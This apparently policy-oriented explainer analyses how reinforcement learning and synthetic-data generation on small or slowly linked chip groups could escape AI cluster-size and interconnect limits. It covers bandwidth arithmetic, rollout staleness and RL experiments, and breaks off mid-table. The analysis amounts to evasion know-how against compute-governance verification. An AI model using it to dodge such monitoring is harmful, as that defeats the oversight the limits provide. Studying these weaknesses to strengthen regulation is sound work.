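# Reinforcement learning on loosely connected chips as a weakness of AI cluster-size limits

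## How frontier models are trained and what cluster-size limits restrict

A cluster-size limit is a rule that restricts groups of connected AI chips above a set total of computing power or memory, or requires their owners to register them. An interconnect limit restricts how much data may pass between chips, or between groups of chips, each second. Governments and researchers have proposed both as ways to monitor or slow the development of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Chips suit this purpose because they are physical objects that inspectors can find and count. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to duplicate and share around the world.

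The designers of these limits mostly had pre-training in mind, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which thousands of chips exchange enormous amounts of data every few seconds. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, and on synthetic data, which is training text that a model writes. Both consist largely of running a model repeatedly, and copies of a model can run in different buildings or countries with only slow links between them. A developer might therefore do much of the work on groups of chips that are too small or too loosely connected for the limits to cover. How serious this weakness is depends first on what data the chips have to exchange at each stage and on exactly where the limits are set.

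### What the chips exchange

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in layers. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To run the model, chips multiply the weights by numbers that represent the tokens and add the results. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training changes the weights, while inference is running the model without changing them. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the power of a chip in FLOP per second.

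In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. The chips compare each prediction with the real token, then work backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. These numbers, one per weight, make up the gradient. The chips use the gradient to adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error, then start on the next batch of text.

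Training a single copy of the model on the whole dataset would take far too long, so developers run many copies in parallel, each on its own group of chips and with its own share of the batch. To keep the copies identical, all the groups average their gradients at the end of every step and apply the same update. This requires moving a lot of data, because the gradient is as large as the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calculates the traffic for Llama. Its 405 billion gradient values, at 16 bits each, come to about 810 gigabytes. Each group of 128 chips has to send and receive that much once per training step, or every 6.2 seconds, which works out to 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.

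Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second. Network engineers state it in bits, while file sizes are in bytes of eight bits each. A lowercase b stands for bits and a capital B for bytes, so Llama's 131 GB/s is about 1,050 Gb/s (sometimes written Gbit/s). Confusing the two units makes several of the limits below look eight times stricter or looser than they are.

A second kind of traffic runs inside each group. Nvidia's H100, the chip that policy writers use as a yardstick, has 80 GB of fast memory, so a model of Llama's size does not fit even on eight of them. Engineers split each copy of the model across many chips, which pass intermediate results to one another at layer after layer, for every batch of tokens. Because delays in this traffic hold up the rest of the computation, manufacturers join small numbers of chips by links much faster than an ordinary data-centre network.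 The joined chips, called a scale-up domain, can work almost as one large chip. A standard H100 server holds eight chips in one domain, and Nvidia's later GB200 NVL72 holds 72.

Inference also needs these inner links, but it does not need traffic between groups, because each group takes in and puts out tokens without waiting for any other group. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. If a training step takes ten seconds, pooling the gradients requires about 260 GB/s for each group of chips. A group of 72 chips that only runs the model, at 10,000 tokens per second per chip and two bytes per token, needs about 1.4 MB/s. These are order-of-magnitude figures, but they differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

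Deployment, or serving the finished model to users, involves only inference. A company can run each copy of the model wherever it has chips and power. The same is true of inference-time scaling, in which the developer gets better answers from a finished model by using more computing power on each answer.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. Part of it is like pre-training on a smaller scale, in that the model learns to imitate worked examples and the chips pool gradients as before. In RL, the model instead produces its own training material.

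To teach a model to write software through reinforcement learning, for example, a developer divides the chips into a trainer and a number of rollout workers. The trainer holds the master copy of the weights and updates them. Each rollout worker is a group of chips that holds a copy of the model and only runs it. A training step begins when the workers receive a batch of programming tasks. The model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at each task. A rollout may run to tens of thousands of tokens, as the model reasons, writes some code, tests it and corrects it. The workers don't need anything from one another while they generate rollouts.

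The next step is to score each rollout. For code, a program can run tests on the attempt and record whether it passes. For math, it can compare the final answer with a known one. Where no such check exists, a second model may grade the attempt, which requires more inference. Each method produces one or two numbers per rollout.

The trainer then collects the rollouts and their scores. In one common recipe, it compares each rollout with the others for the same task and computes a gradient that makes the tokens of the better rollouts more likely and those of the worse ones less likely. If the trainer consists of several copies of the model, they have to pool their gradients just as in pre-training. RL therefore still needs tightly connected chips, but only for the trainer.

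Last, the trainer sends the updated weights to the rollout workers, which engineers call a weight broadcast, and the next step can begin. This is the only large transfer between trainer and workers. The weights of a model like Llama take up 810 GB, while the rollouts are only text. A thousand rollouts of 10,000 tokens each make ten million tokens, or about 20 MB at two bytes per token, plus some bookkeeping. A weight broadcast is still easier to accommodate than the pooling of gradients, because it runs in one direction and the workers do not have to stop for it. They can keep producing rollouts with the old weights while the new ones arrive, but some rollouts will then be stale, meaning they come from a model that is one or more updates out of date.

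Generating synthetic data requires even less network traffic. A model writes text, such as solutions to problems or cleaner versions of web pages, and the developer filters it for quality and trains another model on what remains. The weights of the model writing the text don't change, so each site loads them once and then sends back only text. Training on that text involves as much traffic as ordinary training, but it can happen months later and somewhere else.

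### Two American reporting rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, contained the first prominent definition of a cluster by the links between its machines. It directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the order applied to machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", connected at over 100 Gbit/s and with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second (Federal Register (2023)). Machines could be connected indirectly, so if machine A had a fast link to B, and B to C, all three belonged to the cluster.

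An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the order's threshold for reporting a cluster was near 100,000 H100s. The order did not specify a number format, and counting the chip's faster 8-bit operations would have roughly halved that number. Developers also had to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, whatever chips they used. A cluster exactly at the threshold would need a little under twelve days at its theoretical top speed to perform that many operations. A developer that spread its chips out would have avoided reporting the cluster but would still have had to report such a model.

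One provision of the order combined the two tests. It directed the department to propose that American cloud companies be required to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. For the time being, a model counted as one of these only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster of the kind just described. The provision would not have covered a foreign customer who did the same amount of training across several data centres, none of them large enough alone.

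In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed reporting rule whose conditions differed from the order's (Federal Register (2024)). It raised the networking speed threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, which exempts more clusters with slower links. The capacity threshold stayed at 10^20 operations per second, but was now to be counted "without sparsity", a hardware shortcut that skips zeros and doubles a chip's advertised speed. The rule also dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre, so two half-size data centres with a fast enough line between them could arguably count as one cluster, where the order would have counted neither. The bureau expected the thresholds to cover between zero and fifteen companies.

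The proposed rule's definition of training explicitly included reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of RL in which people's preferences supply the scores, so RL counted towards the 10^26 operations. But the order's cluster test could miss RL, because it covered only chips connected at more than 100 Gbit/s. A line running at exactly 100 Gbit/s carries 12.5 GB per second and could deliver Llama's weights to a rollout worker in about 65 seconds. Both the order and the proposed rule only required reports and did not forbid anything. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which left the proposed rule with no order to carry out.

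### The sixteen-chip line in a draft treaty

A much stricter definition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous AI development. The researchers first circulated the draft in November 2025, and they acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

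The draft would require states to put every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility, open to monitoring, within 120 days. The original version defines a covered cluster as any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if their owner has networked them to run workloads together. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify. The drafters chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. They chose 16 chips partly because few private individuals own that many; a set that size cost around $500,000 in 2025.

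The memory test came in April 2026, after a member of the same team had modelled how an evader might train a large model on many small, unregistered groups of chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) gives the revised wording, under which a cluster also counts if its chips have more fast memory than 16 H100s, which is 1,280 GB. Nvidia's older A100 has the same 80 GB of memory as an H100 but less than a third of the computing power, so the original definition would have allowed about fifty A100s in an unregistered cluster, while the revised one allows sixteen. But 1,280 GB is still more than enough to hold Llama's 810 GB of weights, so a group of chips just under the limit could serve as a rollout worker for a model of that size.

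The draft also prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP, and it requires monitoring from 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. Post-training has a lower limit because dozens of models from before the treaty already took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and many of them are free to download. Nobody can recall those, but states can forbid large modifications to them. All further training of a model that predates the treaty therefore counts as post-training.

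These rules clearly cover RL, since the draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's weights and names RL as an example. The definition does not settle how much of an RL run to count. The rollouts are part of the process in one sense, but generating them changes no weights. An inspector who counts them could reach a total several times higher than one who counts only the trainer's work. Synthetic data is even harder to fit under the definition, because the model that writes it does not change at all.

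The cluster-size limit is meant to make the training ceilings slow to reach on an unregistered cluster. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their theoretical speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the pre-training ceiling of 10^24. Two years is long enough to make cheating on a single cluster unattractive. But at the same speed, the cluster would reach the post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, about a tenth of the time. RL would take longer in practice, since chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train, but an evader with ten such clusters could in principle divide the time by ten.

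The clause about chips that perform workloads together sets no minimum connection speed, so on paper it covers rollout workers on different continents. But violations are hard to detect. If inspectors find sixteen chips in a warehouse, the owner can deny that they are connected to the other sites. The draft forbade small, scattered groups of chips from the start but had no sure way to find them, a general problem that MIRI concedes.

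### Pods and fixed sets

A different approach leaves chips where they are and slows the links between groups of them. In Scher and Thiergart's version, inspectors would ensure that a data centre's chips are grouped into pods of roughly 128. Chips within a pod would communicate at 400 Gb/s or more, but only about 1 Mb/s would pass between pods. Special networking equipment with a physical switch would enforce this limit, and security cameras and occasional visits would confirm that nobody had tampered with it. A large part of the appeal is that inspectors would never need to see the owner's code, data or weights.

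The figure of 1 Mb/s comes from the Llama example. Scher and Thiergart started with the 131 GB/s that ordinary training needs, then assumed an evader who pools gradients a hundred times less often and compresses them a hundredfold, which reduces the requirement to about 13 MB/s. They wanted this evader's training to take about 100 times longer than it would with fast links, so they set the limit at 125 KB/s, or 1 Mb/s. They estimate that inference on Llama needs at most 85 KB/s per pod, which would just fit under that limit. They present the calculation as an illustration of the method, to be redone with better data.

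The bandwidth cap needs to be recalculated for newer hardware. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that DeepSeek-R1 would need 1.4 MB/s on such hardware, eleven times the cap, although their estimate is for a smaller group of chips. Faster chips produce more tokens, which take more bandwidth to send. Compressing the tokens would offset some of this increase. Otherwise the cap has to rise with the hardware, and every increase that helps legitimate inference also helps anyone evading the cluster-size limits.

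At 1 Mb/s, loading Llama's weights into a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that the switch allow full speed from time to time, for example once every 48 hours. For RL, these full-speed periods may matter more than the cap. Broadcasting weights is the same operation as loading a model, so a developer could send fresh weights to every pod during each full-speed period and send rollouts out as text at the capped speed in between. Only experiments can show whether RL still works when the workers' weights are two days stale.

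Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed a predecessor of the pod, the "fixed set", in 2024. The manufacturer would build a small number of chips to communicate quickly with one another and make them hard to network with any others. A fixed set needs no inspectors in the data centre, but it does not cover chips already in use. Pods work with existing chips but require regular physical access, and an owner who decides to break the agreement can change the equipment back. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a related design in which chips encrypt the traffic between them, so that the hardware can restrict how many join together.

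Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small prototype of the pod idea, in a project that Scher supervised. They measured the traffic between two servers with two A100 chips each. Training averaged about 1 GB/s and text inference about 10 KB/s, a difference of some 100,000 times, in line with the theory. They settled on a limit of 1 MB/s, which is eight times Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 Mbit/s. Of the inference workloads, image generation came closest to the limit, with bursts of around 700 KB/s. The prototype was far smaller than a frontier data centre and relied on software that the owner of the chips could easily falsify. It is convincing enough as a check on the basic contrast between pre-training and inference, but it included no RL.

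### Speeds that define and speeds that cap

| Limit | Chips that count together | Size | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | In one data centre and linked above 100 Gbit/s | 10^20 operations per second | Owner reports the cluster |
| Proposed Commerce rule | Linked above 300 Gbit/s | More than 10^20 operations per second | Owner reports every quarter |
| Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | In one place, or linked above 25 Gbit/s, or networked to work together | More than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power, or more than 1,280 GB of memory | Registration and monitoring |
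| Pods of Scher and Thiergart | In one pod | About 128 chips | About 1 Mb/s between pods |

The two American texts and the draft treaty use link speed only to define which chips count as one cluster, so an owner may run links as fast as technology allows. The 1 Mb/s limit between pods, by contrast, is a cap that no link may exceed in normal operation, however few chips it joins. American export rules have also put a cap of sorts on the link speed of the individual chips that Nvidia and others may sell to China.

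The distinction matters to anyone who wants to do RL covertly. Under a defining speed, an evader can keep groups small and the links between them just below that speed. This still allows fast links, since 25 Gbit/s is 25,000 times what a pod gets under a cap. A cap makes slow links compulsory and leaves the evader almost no bandwidth between openings of the switch. It is therefore much harder to evade, but also much harder to impose, because it requires control over the cabling of every data centre, including those that only serve customers.

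Both kinds of limit assume that dangerous training needs many tightly connected chips. For pre-training, past practice supported this assumption. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that developers have traditionally trained language models in huge single clusters, which helped regulators because such clusters are easy to detect and measure. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* describes reliance on large, detectable clusters as common among proposals to govern AI through computing power. Most of the debate since has been about ways to distribute pre-training.

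RL also challenges the belief, because most of its computation was never tightly connected. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list as one drawback of their own mechanism that limits on links may not stop RL, which combines a large amount of inference with a small amount of conventional training. They leave open whether RL could get around the limits and still produce a significant gain in capability.

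## The arithmetic of communication in pre-training and reinforcement learning

The link speed a job needs is the amount of data that has to cross the link, divided by the time available for the transfer. The amount of data is similar in pre-training and RL, because a gradient and a set of weights each contain one number per parameter. But the time available is about ten seconds for pre-training and often more than ten minutes for RL.

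### A gradient every ten seconds

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 32 billion parameters on several groups of chips, each holding a full copy of the model. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, one gradient is 64 GB. Each group sends its own gradient and receives the average, so 128 GB crosses its link at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, the link has to carry 12.8 GB/s, or about 100 Gbit/s, half of it in each direction. Adding more groups does not reduce the traffic on each link, because each group still sends and receives a whole gradient.

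This calculation assumes two bytes per number, but some developers use four. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) puts the gradients of a 32-billion-parameter model at 128 GB, or four bytes per number, which would double the requirement to 200 Gbit/s.

A developer could in principle lengthen the ten seconds between exchanges by letting each group work through more text first. This helps only up to a limit called the critical batch size. Beyond it, extra text barely improves the gradient and wastes computing power, so a run needs a certain number of updates. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts the number for DeepSeek-V3 at about 235,000. Finishing that many updates in 100 days means one every 37 seconds.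 Llama's steps took 6.2 seconds, and bigger clusters tend to shorten steps, so ten seconds is a reasonable middle figure.

Epoch AI calculates that at 60 Mb/s, a typical home upload speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days per update and 5,000 years in total.

The distance between data centres matters much less than the bandwidth of the links between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyses a hypothetical pre-training run across 23 American data centres, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel that distance through fibre. The links between neighbouring sites would have to carry six million Gbit/s, but Epoch AI estimates that the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres.

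### Text in one direction, weights in the other

In RL, workers send rollouts to the trainer, which sends weights back. A batch of 4,096 rollouts, each 8,000 tokens long, takes up 131 MB at four bytes per token. Four bytes is more than needed, since 17 bits are enough to identify any token in Llama's vocabulary.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that sending 62 GB of weights to the workers in an internet-based RL run took 14 minutes on average, or about 590 Mb/s. The weights are nearly 500 times as much data as the text, but sending them needs only about 1/170 of the link speed that pre-training a model of the same size would. The file is nearly the same size (62 GB instead of 64), so almost all of the saving comes from sending it one way only, which gives a factor of two, and from having 14 minutes instead of ten seconds, which gives a factor of 84. The case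 for RL as a loophole therefore depends heavily on whether those 14 minutes are available.

Each broadcast also served for eight updates, because the trainer divided the 4,096 rollouts into eight batches and updated the weights after each. A group of chips exchanging gradients in the conventional way would have moved about a terabyte (1,000 GB) over the same eight updates.

Workers sometimes have to send back much more data. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for any token. Tiny rounding differences can make the trainer pick different experts from the ones the worker used, which adds noise to the gradient. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the coding company Cursor dealt with this by having workers send back their choice of experts for every token at every such layer.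 If a model has 60 of these layers, uses eight experts in each and records each choice in two bytes, this adds 960 bytes per token, and the batch grows from 131 MB to about 32 GB. Divided among 100 workers over 14 minutes, that is about 3 Mb/s per worker, which is feasible on a home connection but too much for the 1 Mb/s pods that Scher and Thiergart proposed.

RL on tasks that involve tools also creates traffic between the model and the simulated computer or website it works on. *RollArt* (2025) puts a single exchange at kilobytes to a few megabytes, with hundreds to thousands of exchanges per rollout. A developer can keep this traffic off the slow link by running the simulations at the same site as the workers.

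### Why pre-training waits and RL does not

In pre-training, the chips must calculate each gradient at the current weights, which they don't have until the exchange from the previous step is complete. The calculation runs backwards through the model, so the chips can send the gradients for the last layers while they work on the rest. This saves at most a few seconds. If the 32-billion-parameter model had to use a link of 590 Mb/s in each direction, every ten seconds of computing would require about 14 minutes of communication, and the chips would be computing for roughly 1% of the time.

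In asynchronous RL, a rollout worker on the same link can be busy nearly all the time, because it keeps generating rollouts with the old weights while the trainer works on those already received. In synchronous RL, the workers stop until they have the new weights, so a slow link delays training much as it does in pre-training.

Pre-training could also use out-of-date information, but this would do more damage than in RL. A late gradient was calculated for weights that have since changed. With a late rollout, only the text is old, and the trainer still calculates the gradient from its current weights. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that delay in RL is a better tradeoff than delay in applying gradients, because a slightly outdated model still produces useful reasoning that earns rewards.

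How much delay a system can hide is a matter of scheduling. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO-2*, give a rule for keeping the trainer busy:

*k* × *T*(train) ≥ *T*(broadcast) + *k* × *R* / *μ*

Here *k* is the number of updates between broadcasts, *T*(train) is the time the trainer needs for one update, *R* is the number of rollouts it uses per update, and *μ* is the number of rollouts all the workers together produce per second. Suppose the trainer takes ten minutes per update and sends out new weights after every second update. A 14-minute broadcast leaves six of every 20 minutes to generate two batches, so the developer needs about 3.3 times as many workers as with an instant broadcast. The rule is cautious because it adds the broadcast and generation times together, as if the workers stopped during the broadcast. Still, it shows that the main effect of a slow link in RL is that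 the developer needs more chips.

The rule also assumes that the trainer has enough bandwidth to reach every worker. If the trainer sent every copy itself, it would need 59 Gbit/s to supply 100 workers at 590 Mbit/s each. Song and colleagues instead have workers forward each piece of the file to the next worker in a chain. In a test with nine machines, this reduced the broadcast time from 1,830 seconds to 1,437 and the trainer's waiting time from 132 seconds per step to zero.

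### Synthetic data as the limiting case

Generating synthetic data is the extreme case of this pattern. The weights are sent only once, which could be done by shipping a disk, and after that only text is transferred.

Starting from published speeds for Llama 3.1 405B, Scher and Thiergart estimate that a pod of 128 H100s would send out about 17 KB/s of generated text, a seventh of their own cap. At that rate, which corresponds to 8,000 tokens per second, a hundred pods would write a trillion tokens in about two weeks without exceeding the cap. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that if most of the cost of training shifted to generating high-quality synthetic data, limits on interconnect would not prevent that work and might not slow training substantially.

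How much protection the limits still give depends on how the cost divides between writing the data and training on it.

### What different speeds allow

Frontier models have far more than 32 billion parameters. The table gives transfer times for a trillion-parameter model, assuming one byte per weight for the broadcast, two bytes per gradient, and a link that runs at full speed in both directions.

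| Link speed | One weight broadcast (1 TB) | One gradient exchange (2 TB each way) | Text of 4,096 rollouts (131 MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s, the line in the 2023 executive order | 80 seconds | 2.7 minutes | 0.01 seconds |
| 25 Gbit/s, the line in MIRI's draft treaty | 5 minutes | 11 minutes | 0.04 seconds |
| 590 Mb/s, the average in INTELLECT-2 | 3.8 hours | 7.5 hours | 2 seconds |
| 1 Mb/s, the cap between pods | 93 days | 185 days | 17 minutes |

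Real transfers fall within this range. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a time of 87.5 minutes for sending a full trillion-parameter model between two Amazon cloud regions. At two bytes per weight, that is about 3 Gbit/s.

At 25 Gb/s, conventional pre-training of the trillion-parameter model is impractical because every ten seconds of computing would require an 11-minute exchange. A five-minute broadcast, however, fits easily into an RL run that updates its workers every 20 minutes. At 590 Mb/s, RL becomes difficult for a model this large but remains easy for one with 32 billion parameters. At 1 Mb/s, full broadcasts are impractical and only the text can be sent. A limit anywhere from several hundred Mb/s to a few tens of Gb/s would therefore stop conventional pre-training of the largest models while leaving most RL feasible. A regulator would have to set the limit far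 lower to obstruct RL as well.

Pre-training over slow links is more practical for smaller models. At 25 Gbit/s, the 32-billion-parameter model would need about 20 seconds per gradient exchange, so pre-training would run at a third of its normal speed. A developer determined to evade the limits might accept that slowdown.

The draft treaty is somewhat stricter than its row suggests, because Scher and colleagues apply the 25 Gbit/s threshold to the combined bandwidth of all links between machines. To stay below it, an evader with 100 workers could give each only 250 Mbit/s, and broadcasting the weights would take nearly nine hours. Forwarding the weights from worker to worker wouldn't help, because those links also count towards the total.

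Pre-training can need much less communication if it departs from the conventional method. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains by itself for many steps before the groups pool their accumulated changes. With 100 steps between exchanges, the 32-billion-parameter example needs about 1 Gbit/s instead of 100, which is close to the figure for RL. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's inventors went up to 500 steps with only a small loss in performance. But the loss grows with the number of groups, and going from one to eight was equivalent to losing about a third of the computing power. Pre-training can thus approach the low communication needs of RL, but only by changing its method and becoming less efficient, while asynchronous RL already has most of the savings in communication.

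### Where the arithmetic can fail

The calculation for RL assumes that generating the rollouts takes at least as long as the broadcast, which may not be true for short tasks. Miahi and Belilovsky consider a model with 7 billion parameters whose workers need new weights every 50 seconds. Keeping the chips busy 90% of the time would take about 20 Gbit/s, over thirty times the speed of INTELLECT-2's broadcasts, even though the model is less than a quarter of the size. The required speed is inversely proportional to the interval between updates, so at 14 minutes the same model would need only about 1.2 Gbit/s, even if the workers stopped for every transfer.

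Current practice favours long intervals between updates. Jiang and colleagues report that generation takes over 70% of the running time when a model learns to use tools over many turns. A developer with short tasks could also collect more rollouts before each update, though this would probably bring the same diminishing returns as an oversized batch in pre-training.

A worker also has to hold the whole model. The draft treaty's memory limit of 1,280 GB leaves room for a trillion parameters at one byte each, with 280 GB left for the rollouts in progress, but not at two bytes each. Cursor used a four-bit format, about half a byte per parameter, for the expert layers of its trillion-parameter model, so the memory limit probably constrains only models well above that size.

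If a model is too large for one site, the evader can split it between two, but then a long list of intermediate results must cross the link for every token. For a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, the list has 16,384 numbers, or about 33 KB at two bytes each, compared with about two bytes for the token itself. A 25 Gbit/s link could carry the results for 95,000 tokens per second. A 590 Mbit/s link could carry about 2,250, still more than the roughly 1,000 that 16 H100s generate with Llama. Under the pod cap, the link could carry only four tokens per second. Each rollout would also be slower, because the results for each token must cross the link before the next token can begin, and the sites would have to work on many rollouts at once to compensate.

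The remaining assumption is that the trainer can learn from stale rollouts. Some staleness arises even without slow links, because long rollouts overlap with many updates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes RL in which workers receive new weights after every update, but tokens are still five versions old on average when the trainer uses them. A slow broadcast adds to the staleness. If the trainer makes an update every 20 minutes and can learn from rollouts up to six updates old, new weights have to arrive within two hours, minus the time it takes to generate the rollouts. For the trillion-parameter model, that requires at least 1.1 Gbit/s.

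At 590 Mb/s, the broadcast would take longer than 11 updates. Song and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model learned about as well as usual with rollouts up to six updates old, but that training could become unstable at 11. An evader could slow the trainer down, look for a training method that tolerates older rollouts, or send less data. Sending less data looks promising because Jiang and colleagues report that only 1–2% of the stored weights change in a typical step.

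## Experiments on delayed and compressed updates in reinforcement learning

Researchers have tested how much stale rollouts harm learning and how far developers can shrink the weight broadcast, mainly to get more work out of expensive chips. Most ran their experiments inside one fast cluster and added the delay deliberately. This keeps comparisons clean but leaves out the dropped connections and uneven speeds of real long-distance links.

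### Correcting for old rollouts

In RL, a model's "policy" is the way it chooses its next token. Learning is on-policy when the rollouts come from the same weights that the trainer is about to change, and off-policy when they come from any other version. Off-policy rollouts are a skewed sample of what the current model would do. For example, many of them may contain a mistake that the model now rarely makes.

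Trainers correct for this by calculating a ratio for each token:

*r* = (probability of the token under the current weights) / (probability under the weights that generated it)

If the current model would choose a token half as often as the old one did, *r* is 0.5 and the token counts half as much. Very large ratios would let a few tokens dominate the update, so most recipes also limit, or clip, the ratio. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the common recipe that compares each rollout with others for the same task, each token contributes

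min( *r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A* )

*A* is the advantage, which is the rollout's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the permitted range with the nearest limit of that range. A typical *ε* is 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose a model attempts a problem four times and succeeds once, scoring 1, 0, 0 and 0. The advantage is 1.73 for the correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. A token in the correct attempt had a probability of 0.20 when the worker generated it and has 0.30 now, so *r* is 1.5. The unclipped term is 2.60 and the clipped term is 2.08. The formula takes the smaller, which doesn't depend on the token's current probability, so the token has no further effect on the weights. For a token with the same ratio in a wrong attempt, the terms are −0.87 and −0.69. The unclipped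 term is now smaller, so the trainer keeps lowering the token's probability.

The formula therefore doesn't limit large ratios in wrong attempts. With *r* at 100, the token would contribute −58. Jaghouar and colleagues found that this gap was a major cause of sudden jumps in the gradient, some of which ended with the model collapsing. They capped the ratio in wrong attempts at 4, which reduces the −58 to −2.3, and training became much more stable.

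Even with clipping, the correction is approximate. The probability of a whole rollout is the product of its token probabilities, so if every token had a ratio of 1.01, a rollout of 1,000 tokens would have a ratio of about 21,000. GRPO avoids such large ratios by correcting one token at a time, but this ignores how the earlier tokens affected the chance of reaching the later ones. The error is small while the two versions of the model are similar and grows as they diverge.

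### From a few updates to a few dozen

Before the INTELLECT-2 run, Jaghouar and colleagues tested the effect of delay on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They repeated an existing synchronous run on math problems, with a context of only 2,048 tokens, and increased the number of steps by which the workers' weights lagged behind the trainer's. Even with a lag of four steps, rewards rose along the same curve as in the synchronous run.

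In the 32-billion-parameter run that followed, the rollouts came from weights at least two steps old. With eight updates per step, that is a delay of at least 16 updates. The trainer did not correct for this part of the delay, because it calculated its ratios from the weights at the start of the current step instead of the older weights that had produced the rollouts. The model's rewards still rose significantly.

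Developers have good reason to accept some delay even when all their chips are in one building. *AReaL* (Fu et al., 2025) presented an asynchronous RL system. To illustrate the waste it avoids, Fu and colleagues' slides describe a batch in which most rollouts take ten minutes and one takes two hours. A synchronous system needs two hours for the batch, and most of its chips are idle for most of that time. Developers will therefore probably keep improving delay-tolerant RL whether or not any government limits their clusters.

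Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, measured how much delay training can tolerate. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems using 128 H100s, 48 for generating rollouts and 80 for training. In the conventional method, the workers generate enough rollouts for several updates before training on them, so the last update in each round uses the oldest data. The model learned equally well per rollout whether rounds had 8 or 16 updates. Learning was slower and unstable with 32 updates per round, and the run failed with 64.

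PipelineRL sends new weights to the workers after every update. The workers pause briefly and then continue their unfinished rollouts, so a long rollout may contain tokens from many versions of the model. Some early tokens were more than 50,000 rollouts, or about 49 updates, behind the trainer, but most were much fresher. The system reached the same reward about twice as fast as the conventional method with rounds of 32, though Piché and colleagues partly estimated the conventional method's speed from tests on fewer chips. This speedup does not carry over to chips on slow links, because PipelineRL needs a fast network for its constant broadcasts. The conventional runs are more relevant to such chips because they show how well a model learns when new weights arrive less often.

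The largest published comparison is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. A typical run had 80 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, 64 generating rollouts and 16 training. They described each run by a curve:

score = *S* + (*L* − *S*) / (1 + (*M* / *C*)^*B*)

Here *S* is the starting score, *L* the limit the score approaches, *C* the computing power used so far, *M* the amount needed for half the gain, and *B* the steepness of the rise. The curve shows whether a delay slows learning or lowers the limit.

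For a model with 8 billion parameters, PipelineRL's method worked equally well with maximum delays of four and eight updates. It was faster than the conventional method with rounds of eight, but it is less clear whether it also raised the limit. According to an appendix to the paper, it did. In runs of 16,000 chip-hours, however, switching back to the conventional method changed the limit by no more than the margin of error of 0.02, and the conference slides of Khatri and colleagues list the choice of method under training efficiency. The runs are better evidence than the remark in the appendix, so the method probably affects mainly speed.

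They then trained the same model with the eight-update delay for 100,000 chip-hours and 7,400 updates. Its score closely followed the curve they had fitted to the first half of the run. This is good evidence that a short delay does not cause damage that appears only after long training.

### When a run collapses

The number of updates is a crude measure of delay, because some updates change a model much more than others. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the learning rate and the number of updates between broadcasts, training Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters using plain GRPO with no extra correction for staleness. The table shows how many updates each setting completed before the reward dropped suddenly and severely. The number was the same for both models.

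| Learning rate | Broadcast every 8 updates | Every 16 updates | Every 32 updates |
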